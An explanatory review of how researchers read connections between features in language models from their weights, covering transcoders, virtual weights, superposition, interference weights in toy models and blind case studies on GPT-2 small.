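# Do weight-based connections between features in language models reveal real structure?

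## How a connection between two features is read from the weights

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. For language models, researchers usually start by breaking the model's internal activity into features, which are directions or units that tend to be active for one recognisable thing, such as Chinese text or sums ending in 5. They then try to find out which features drive which others. One way is to run the model on a prompt and trace what happens. Another, which needs no prompts, is to multiply together the weights (the numbers set during training) on the path from one feature to another. The product is a connection strength that holds for every input, and computing it for all pairs gives a single wiring diagram of the model.

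Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from such a diagram. Many of its large connections have no effect in practice, and some make the model's predictions worse. The calculation behind it is simple, essentially an inner product.

### Inside a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an embedding) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give each earlier token, and brings over transformed versions of those tokens' vectors according to these weights. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each number in the result through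 a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

For reading connections, the important fact is how these parts combine. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the computation in layer $l$ as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h}\text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

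where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. Each part adds its output to the vector already there and overwrites nothing. At any depth, then, the vector is a plain sum of the token's embedding and whatever the earlier heads and MLPs have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream, and it is common to speak of components as reading from it and writing to it.

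After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of ln 4,096, or about 8.32 nats. Their model's loss started slightly higher, at 8.93, and fell to about 3.33, the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 28. A rise of 0.01 nats in the average loss means that the geometric mean of the right token's probability has dropped by about 1%.

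### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

Researchers moved away from using neurons as the units of a wiring diagram, although they seem the obvious choice. The model's own weights already lead into and out of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the observations behind this change: single neurons fired on several unrelated inputs, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and some facts seemed to depend on many neurons at once. Researchers call a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs polysemantic. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that in a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project the same year found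 about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Superposition became the leading explanation. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles and some overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Feature A pushes a number up from zero and feature B pushes it down. A ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero, then recovers A, and a ReLU applied to the negated number recovers B. This fails only when both features are active together. If each is rare, that almost never happens, and the share of variance left unexplained approaches zero. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

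So a model can gain by packing features densely, provided that few of them are active at a time. But dense packing causes interference, which means that reading along one feature's direction also picks up any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

Researchers now dispute how much of this applies to the neurons of modern models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned features that replaced them. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report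 that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised one model's loss by only 2.9%, though they still count some neurons as truly polysemantic. The calculation below also works on neurons, since they too have input and output vectors, but most work on weight-based connections has used learned features.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

The standard tool for finding such features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that researchers train on the activations of an already trained model. It expands an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original vector from that list. Its training loss penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and feature activity, which keeps the number of active features low.

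Each SAE feature has its own encoder vector and decoder vector. To compute the feature's activation, the SAE takes the inner product of the encoder vector with the input, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then multiplies the decoder vector by this activation and adds the result to the output.

SAEs can show what is present in the residual stream, but they make a poor basis for a wiring diagram. Suppose one SAE feature lies before an MLP and another lies after it. Any influence of the first on the second has to go through a great many neurons, and how strongly each neuron responds to a change depends on everything else in the input. Dunefsky and colleagues put this in terms of derivatives. If $z$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $z'$ that of the later one and $y$ the activation of the MLP, a standard measure of influence is

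$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

and the last factor changes from input to input. They give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that turns out, on some prompt, to drive a later feature. Would English surnames drive it too? Are there inputs on which the Polish feature fires and the later one stays silent? A measurement on one prompt settles neither question.

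A transcoder removes the obstacle by changing what the network has to reproduce. It has the same form as an SAE,

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Researchers can then put it in the MLP's place. The nonlinearity now sits inside each feature, at the step that sets its activation. Between one feature's output and a later feature's input there is only the residual stream, and the stream only adds. The link between the two features is therefore linear.

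The linearity holds only for the later feature's pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each MLP by a factor that varies with the input, so researchers treat that factor as a constant.

The change of target seems to make features little harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The samples are too small for that difference to be meaningful, but large enough to show a serious loss of interpretability.

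In an ordinary transcoder each feature writes at a single layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

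where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. The reason for the extra decoders is that models often repeat and strengthen the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1.

This makes the diagram simpler, but it describes a slightly different model. If the original model builds up "Copenhagen" step by step, the CLT doesn't show those steps. The CLT also imitates the original imperfectly. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, from a set that left out the easiest cases. Strictly, connections between transcoder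 features describe this replacement model, and separate experiments are needed to show that the original works the same way.

### The virtual weight

Take a source feature $s$ that reads at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ that reads at a later layer $\ell_t$. When the source has activation $a_s$, it adds $a_s$ times its first decoder vector to the stream at layer $\ell_s$, then $a_s$ times its next decoder vector one layer up, and so on. Nothing erases these additions. By the time the stream reaches the target, they have accumulated into $a_s$ times the sum of the decoder vectors. The target takes the inner product of the whole stream with its encoder vector, and since the inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, the source's share separates from everything else in the stream. That share is $a_s V_{st}$, with

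$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

$V_{st}$ is the virtual weight. The sum ends before layer $\ell_t$ because the target reads the residual stream before that layer's MLP adds its output. In per-layer transcoders, each feature has only one decoder vector, so the formula reduces to the inner product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector.

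For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, the source is at layer 3, and the target is at layer 5. The source's decoder vectors are (1, 0) for layer 3 and (0.5, 0.5) for layer 4, which sum to (1.5, 0.5). The target's encoder vector is (0.8, 0.6), so the virtual weight is 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. If the source has activation 2 on a prompt, it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the target's pre-activation. If the target fires only when its pre-activation reaches 4, other inputs must supply the remaining 1. When the source is off, it contributes zero, but the virtual weight is still 1.5.

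The same arithmetic works with a token's embedding in place of the decoder vector, and the result is how strongly that token directly excites the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From the weights alone, they could guess that the feature fires on East European, mostly Polish, surnames.

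A virtual weight is zero only if the two vectors are exactly at right angles. In the example above, an encoder vector of (−1, 3) would give a weight of zero, and turning it slightly in either direction would make the weight nonzero. With far more features than dimensions, nearly every pair is connected to some degree. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this as superposition of the weights themselves. If the features in two layers share space, the connections between those features have to share it too. Some of the resulting connections are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Researchers call these interference weights, and they can be large.

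There are also many connections to look through. A CLT with 10 million features has close to fifty trillion pairs of features in different layers. Even the one-layer, 2.9-million-parameter model that Turner and colleagues trained expands to about 331 million virtual weights. The formula covers only the direct route through the stream at a single token position, but a source can also affect a target through attention heads or intermediate features.

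### One prompt or all of them

Most published work on circuits between features describes single prompts, mainly through attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which while the model processed one text. Each arrow's strength is the source feature's activation times the weight from source to target, including whatever attention carried between positions on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues show a graph for the made-up title "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG)". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter, and those feed a feature that promotes "DAG".

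An inactive feature contributes nothing, so it never appears in an attribution graph, however large its virtual weights. Attribution graphs therefore avoid much of the interference problem, which Olah and colleagues say was their main reason for studying them. But each graph covers only one run of the model. In their part of a joint review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare the graphs to execution traces, which record a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

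Global weights, meaning connection strengths intended to hold across all inputs, would be closer to the program itself. With a readable set of them, a researcher could find out what can switch a given feature on, including on inputs nobody has tried. That would settle the question about Polish and English surnames. It would also matter for safety, because developers want to find harmful behaviour before an unusual prompt triggers it. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering might even help anticipate problems in models that do not exist yet. Olah and colleagues hold that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability requires global analysis. This is a long-range goal, and it has become less central. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted substantially over the past year towards work with nearer-term uses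 in safety.

### What "meaningful" could mean

People may mean three different things when they call a connection meaningful. It may be recognisable, so that a person who looks at the two features can see why one should excite or suppress the other. The model may use it, so that removing it changes the output. Or it may be useful, so that removing it makes the model's predictions worse. Turner and colleagues measure the last two separately. They define a connection's effectiveness as how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse, and its helpfulness as how much the loss rises on average when they remove it. A connection must have some effect to help or harm the predictions, but a large effect can do either.

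Two features with obviously related labels can have a large virtual weight between them but never be active on the same token, so the connection is never used. Shi and colleagues make the same point about individual features, noting that a good description in words is no evidence that the network uses the feature.

A large weight doesn't guarantee any of the three. In the one-layer model, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective ones from the same token, and its small effect is always in the wrong direction. Turner and colleagues also found connections that the model clearly uses but would perform better without. One feature in their model responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, and its most harmful connections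 to the logits are mixed in with helpful ones, even among those with large effects.

Useful connections can look wrong at first. Another feature in the same model fires on line breaks inside code, and some of its most helpful incoming connections are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. These connections make sense only if you know that attention also excites the feature on those tokens and that the negative weights cancel this excitation.

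Effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over a particular body of text, and a connection that scores near zero on that text is still part of the model. Olah and colleagues call interference weights "real" in this limited sense, and mention a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a network fail. If that is right, a connection that does nothing on ordinary text could still matter a good deal on text designed to exploit it.

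## Toy models in which the true connections are known

Nobody knows the correct connections in a trained language model, so nobody can prove that a virtual weight that looks wrong is wrong. Toy models avoid this problem because researchers choose the circuit themselves. They train a small network to imitate it using too few dimensions, then compare the network's connections with the ones they chose.

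Some mismatch between the virtual weights and the true connections is unavoidable when a network compresses $n$ features into $m < n$ dimensions and then reads them out again. If $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the features and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands them, the matrix of virtual weights is $U = W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$, which has at most $m$ linearly independent rows. Even the simplest circuit, in which every feature connects only to itself, needs $n$ independent rows, so training cannot produce it exactly. Olah and colleagues call the resulting overlap between connections weight superposition.

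### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to return their own input after compressing it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With five features and two dimensions, what the network represented depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When they were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon.

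Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and the others 144°. If each direction has length 1, the virtual weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

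The intended table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. This one has the right diagonal, but ten of its other entries are 0.309 and ten are −0.809, which is nearly as large in magnitude as the 1s on the diagonal. Rearranging the directions would not help much, because the squares of the twenty wrong entries add up to 7.5, which Shi and colleagues show is the minimum for five directions of length 1 in a plane.

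The network still works quite well, because the ReLU removes much of the error. Suppose feature 1 has value 1 and the others are off. The five readings are then the first row of the table, and the ReLU turns both −0.809s into zeros. A bias of −0.309 removes the two positive errors, but it also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.691. Longer feature vectors can bring that reading back up to 1, but weaker inputs still come back too low. An input of 0.5 comes back as about 0.28, and anything below 0.309 comes back as zero.

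When two features are active, whether the network recovers them depends on which two they are. With the vectors still at length 1 and the bias at −0.309, the network returns both features correctly if neighbours 1 and 2 are fully on. If 1 and 3 are fully on instead, they nearly cancel, and each has a value of 0.191 before the bias and zero after it. Feature 2, which lies between them and is off, has a value of 0.618 before the bias and 0.309 after it. The network therefore misses both active features and reports an inactive one. If each feature is on 10% of the time, independently of the others, any particular pair is on together only 1% of the time, which makes such errors rare enough to be tolerable.

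### A hundred features and two random seeds

Elhage and colleagues were studying how a network stores features. Olah and colleagues treat the same network as a very small circuit in which each feature should connect only to itself. Their first version has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature is on 2% of the time. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, 100 are real. The other 9,900 can't all be small, because if every direction has length 1, the bound that gives 7.5 for the pentagon puts their root-mean-square size at 0.20 or more.

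Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the training data, and plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had stopped training early because the plots then looked more like those from the 2023 study of a one-layer language model. In fully trained networks, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed.

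The task fixes the diagonal but not which features end up as neighbours, because the features are independent and interchangeable. This suggests testing real models by training two of them and keeping only the connections they share.

The test is less reliable when features are correlated. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that correlations in the input constrain how a network arranges its features, so networks trained separately on similar data develop similar interference. Because language is full of correlations, two language models could share a connection that benefits neither.

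### Two definitions of interference

For interference weights to be something one can measure, they need a definition, and Olah and colleagues give two main ones.

One compares each weight with an ideal. Imagine removing the bottleneck and training every virtual weight as a free parameter. The value it would reach is the ideal weight, and interference is whatever is left over:

$$U_{ij} = U_{ij}^{\text{ideal}} + U_{ij}^{\text{interference}}$$

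The other uses a weight's helpfulness, the rise in the loss from removing that weight alone:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij})$$

A weight counts as real if the result is positive and as interference otherwise. Turner and colleagues later used this definition for their trained transformer.

The definitions give different results because the comparison with an ideal splits each weight into a real part and interference, whereas the loss test classifies the whole weight as one or the other. Compression tends to shrink real connections, so a connection with an ideal weight of 1 might have an observed weight of 0.7. Comparing the two gives −0.3 of interference, while the loss test counts the connection as real.

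The definitions can also disagree completely. In the pentagon without a bias, when features 1 and 2 are on, feature 3 receives −0.809 from feature 1 and 0.309 from feature 2. The sum is −0.5, so the ReLU correctly returns zero. The ideal weight from feature 1 to feature 3 is zero, so the whole −0.809 is interference by the first definition. But deleting only that weight makes feature 3 wrongly read 0.309. The weight is useful on this input only because it cancels another interference weight, and deleting both makes feature 3 correct again.

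In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) object to scoring weights one at a time, because the effect of removing one weight depends on which others are still there. They prefer to rank all the weights, keep the top $k$, remove the rest together, and measure how the loss changes as $k$ varies.

The ideal weights also have problems. Training a network with more room might change the features themselves or add useful connections that the compressed network never had. Olah and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that in practice one might instead learn which virtual weights to switch off, with a small penalty for each one kept.

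Both definitions also require too much storage or computation for large models. Finding the ideal weights means storing a table with one entry for every pair of features and training it on a lot of data. The loss test avoids the storage but needs a separate ablation for every pair. Olah and colleagues already train transcoders with tens of millions of features, and they worry that billions may eventually be necessary.

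### A circuit where size is no guide

Olah and colleagues had reason to think that interference weights in real models are not always small enough to remove with a threshold. In the 2023 study, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as plain text) had apparently real and apparently spurious connections that overlapped in size. Olah's team looked for a toy model with the same problem.

The circuit to imitate is now $y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, and the network has separate matrices for compressing and expanding:

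$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b)$$

The toy model has 128 features in 16 dimensions. The true connections in $A$ lie within eight blocks of 16 features each. Within a block, each possible connection exists with probability 0.1 and has a strength between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. Every entry of $v$ is −0.1, and each input feature is on 30% of the time. In the trained network, real and interference weights overlap so heavily in size that no threshold separates them.

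This shows that interference can produce the pattern seen in the language model. It is weaker evidence that interference did produce it, because Olah and colleagues chose the settings to get that pattern. They wanted overlapping sizes, and two seeds that neither agreed on everything nor settled into two sharply different solutions. They found settings that gave all of this, but none where it lasted once training had converged. The model also has about 38 features on at once, on average, in 16 dimensions, which is far from the sparse activity that keeps interference low in superposition.

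Arora and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from its description. They tried various changes to the code and training settings, and only freezing $W_{\text{down}}$ consistently reproduced the published behaviour. A network trained this way cannot change where its input features go and can learn only how to read them, so this experiment closely resembles the original but does not quite replicate it.

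### Cheap ways to find the real weights

Nobody can run the loss test on every connection in a large model, so Olah and colleagues tried four scores that take less compute. The first was the size of the virtual weight. The second, expected residual attribution (ERA), also depends on how much the source feature typically contributes when the target is active. The third, target-weighted ERA (TWERA), gives more importance to cases where the target is strongly active. The fourth was how often the two features fire together.

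They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They ranked the weights by each score, then measured precision (the share of the top-ranked weights that are real) and recall (the share of all real weights that are top-ranked). They argued that recall is the wrong target because some real weights matter far more than others. When they replaced it with "loss gain", the sum of $\Delta L$ over the selected weights, the scores looked much more promising. Presumably many of the real weights that the scores missed were minor. But loss gain adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and as the pentagon shows, the effect of removing several together can differ from that sum.

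In their version of the model, Arora and colleagues compared the four scores with methods that use gradients of the loss. One of these, Expected Gradients, estimates a weight's contribution from the slope of the loss at random points between the weight's removal and its full value. Another, their own, learns a score for every weight so that keeping only the top-ranked weights gives a low loss whatever the cutoff. At least in a model of this size, both methods did far better than all four scores and came close to a perfect ranking by $\Delta L$. With one version of the learned ranking, discarding the lowest-ranked weights even gave a lower loss than leaving the network intact.

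The information needed to separate real weights from interference was therefore available, but the scores that were quick to compute left much of it unused. The gradient methods need the loss itself and a score for each virtual weight, which is feasible for the 16,384 weights in this tiny model but not for the trillions of pairs in a large transcoder.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, can recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a short list of sums. It might reconstruct the larger, uncompressed circuit directly, without the ranking, if the small network's weights were sums of this kind, but they may not be. Olah and colleagues give the example of two features that each have to be doubled and are stored in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but the sum of what each feature needs would be 4. Shi and colleagues point out that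 at least one method for splitting trained weights into components also assumes that weights add up this way, and that nobody has tested whether such methods separate real circuits from interference where the interference is known.

### Is interference only noise?

An interference weight pushes in the same direction every time its source feature is on, and someone who knows the weights can exploit that consistency. Olah and colleagues nevertheless describe interference weights as "essentially noise".

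In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain that an attack could work by slightly activating many features that overlap with the target feature. Each one adds a negligible amount, but the total is enough to overcome the bias that normally suppresses interference. They tested this on toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the same sizes as in Olah and colleagues' first model. Networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. Conversely, training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs left the networks with less superposition.

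Stevinson and colleagues went further and predicted the attacks on a small linear classifier, using only the feature directions to calculate which change to the input would do the most damage. The attacks found by a standard search pointed in nearly the same directions as the predicted ones, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though networks can be vulnerable without it.

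The case is weaker outside toy models. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real image classifier, so they could only compare more and less robust versions, using the error of a sparse autoencoder as an indirect measure of superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) confirms their toy result but finds that the robust networks represent fewer features, so part of the improvement comes from losing features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, and that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's size. These experiments don't establish that interference weights make language models easier to attack, though it is plausible that they do.

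Interference can also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress and rebuild lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000. Words that tend to appear together ended up with overlapping directions, so that "December" helped the network to rebuild "Christmas". A network with unlimited room would rebuild each word from itself alone, so by that standard the link from "December" to "Christmas" is interference, but it improves the compressed network's output. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, between unrelated features packed together to save space, from structural interference, which reflects a relationship between features. Deleting every overlap to remove incidental interference would also remove structural interference.

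Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. But they say they are "not fully convinced", and that whether global analysis is possible at all may depend on the answer. A toy model cannot settle the question, since nothing in it corresponds to a good or bad aim. The doubt seems most serious for crafted inputs, because if one makes a model do something harmful through interference, a diagram with the interference removed will not show how.

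### How far the results carry

Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their note like early results that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting, and attach "low confidence" to all of its claims. The note does show that interference weights arise in a simple network, that they can be as large as real ones, and that a weight's effect on the loss can be used to distinguish the two. It does not show how common interference weights are in language models, or whether any of the scores that take little compute works there.

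The least realistic assumption in the main experiments is probably that features are independent. In an appendix, Olah and colleagues tried two groups of 100 features, with features from only one group active at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Features from different groups never fire together, so overlap between them does not increase the network's loss.

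Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that allows for this. They define the effective interference between two features as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations when they are. An overlap of −0.8 between features that never fire together counts for nothing. An overlap of 0.1 between features that are both on a fifth of the time, with $M_{ij} = 1$, gives 0.02. The measure describes how features combine, and its sign does not reveal whether the combination helps the network.

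Toy models also start with the correct features, because the researchers built them in. In a language model, the features come from a transcoder or a similar method, which may merge two features or split one. A strange connection may therefore result from a wrongly identified feature, and removing interference weights would not fix that.

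## Case studies of single features

The true connections between features in language models are unknown, so researchers began by taking one feature, listing its strongest connections, and checking whether the list made sense. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did this for the one-layer transformer whose patterns Olah and colleagues later reproduced in toy models.

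### From a feature to the next token

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of the model's 512 MLP neurons, and most of their analysis uses an SAE with 4,096 features. Because the model has only one layer, a feature's output goes straight to the logits, and its effect on them is linear apart from a final rescaling. Multiplying the feature's decoder vector by the MLP's output matrix, and then by the matrix that produces the logits, gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. This number, the logit weight, is how much the active feature raises or lowers that token's score. It is a virtual weight whose target is an output token instead of another feature.

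Logit weights are useful evidence because the SAE was trained only on activations, so it could have learned features that reflect patterns in the text but have no sensible effect on the output.

One feature fires mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. In a histogram of its logit weights, most of the vocabulary forms a large hump around zero, and Arabic characters and their component bytes form a much smaller hump far to the right. A Hebrew feature has the same two humps. For a feature that fires on DNA sequences, the top tokens are all strings of nucleotide letters, such as "AGT" and "GCC".

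The base64 feature is less clear-cut, because no clear gap separates its weights to base64 tokens from its weights to the rest of the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues think this comes from the text. For example, the token "fr" can be part of a base64 string, but it is also a common abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the model to promote it only weakly. A middling weight could therefore be a weak but real connection or interference, and the histogram doesn't show which.

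In these 2023 histograms, Bricken and colleagues coloured each token by how strongly it is associated with their own description of the feature. Olah and colleagues drew a similar histogram for a toy model, but coloured each weight by its effect on the loss. Bricken and colleagues' histograms therefore show that the tokens with the largest weights fit the description, but they do not show whether those weights help the model.

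Bricken and colleagues intervened on the features to test whether they had the expected effects. In one passage, setting the Arabic feature to zero made the Arabic tokens less likely and a full stop more likely. When they held features at a high value, the model produced text that matched the features' labels. But these experiments switch all of a feature's logit weights on or off together, so they provide little evidence about any single connection.

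### The same feature in two models

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random seed. It also had an Arabic feature. The two features' activations correlated at 0.91 over about 41 million tokens, but their logit weights correlated at only 0.23. Arabic tokens had high weights in both models, while the weights for other tokens were largely unrelated. Bricken and colleagues suggested that those weights were interference, and the toy models later made this explanation more plausible.

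The gap was even larger for a feature that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predicts the full stop that comes next. The two models' versions of the feature had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative logit-weight correlation. The full stop was the only token with a high weight in both models.

A feature's effect on tokens that other parts of the network have already made implausible may not matter to the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues therefore tried a measure that ignores most of those tokens. They multiplied a feature's activation at each position by its logit weight for the token that came next. On this measure, features that fired on the same text in both models also tended to have similar effects. So the few connections that matter in practice seem to be reproducible, even though most are not.

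"Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that its Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew features were cherry-picked because a simple program can recognise such text. In a broader test, Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then judged from the explanation whether the feature should promote a given token. Half of the tokens came from the top of the feature's logit weights, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. This is better evidence than the histograms, since nobody picked the features for their neat connections. But the test is fairly easy, and Claude still got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

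### Guessing what a feature does without seeing the text

A researcher who already knows what a feature fires on can easily find connections that fit and overlook those that don't. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to avoid this with nine "blind case studies". They picked random transcoder features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, guessed what each one responds to, and only then looked at the text that activates it.

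The researchers could use the weights freely, and could use activations on real prompts as long as they never saw the words. For example, they could know that a feature fired on token 37 of prompt 5,701, but not what token 37 was. First-layer features often stand for single tokens, so knowing which are active can reveal much of a prompt. In seven of the nine studies, the researchers therefore didn't look at first-layer activations either.

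One of the two less restricted studies went as follows:

1. The feature had an activation of 11.91 on token 37. Two first-layer features at the same position contributed strongly, and the tokens that most excite them are all variants of the semicolon. A seventh-layer feature also contributed, and its top connections from the first layer included the same two semicolon features. Token 37 was therefore probably a semicolon.
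2. Other contributions came through attention from earlier tokens. Token 36 had a feature for years, such as "1973", and token 31 had one for an opening parenthesis. At token 35 was a seventh-layer feature whose top two connections from the first layer were a feature for East European surnames and one for English surnames.
3. The pattern so far was a parenthesis, some unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. A second prompt also had a parenthesis and a year, along with a feature linked to "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer".
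4. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text, and the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

The second step is good evidence that at least some global weights are meaningful. Of the 24,576 features in the first-layer transcoder, the two with the largest weights to that seventh-layer feature both represented surnames. Interference alone seems unlikely to produce that result.

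The nine results were:

| Guess | What the text showed | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| "Told" or "said" in an interview | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
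| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing something, in general | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A local context feature | Failure |
| Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

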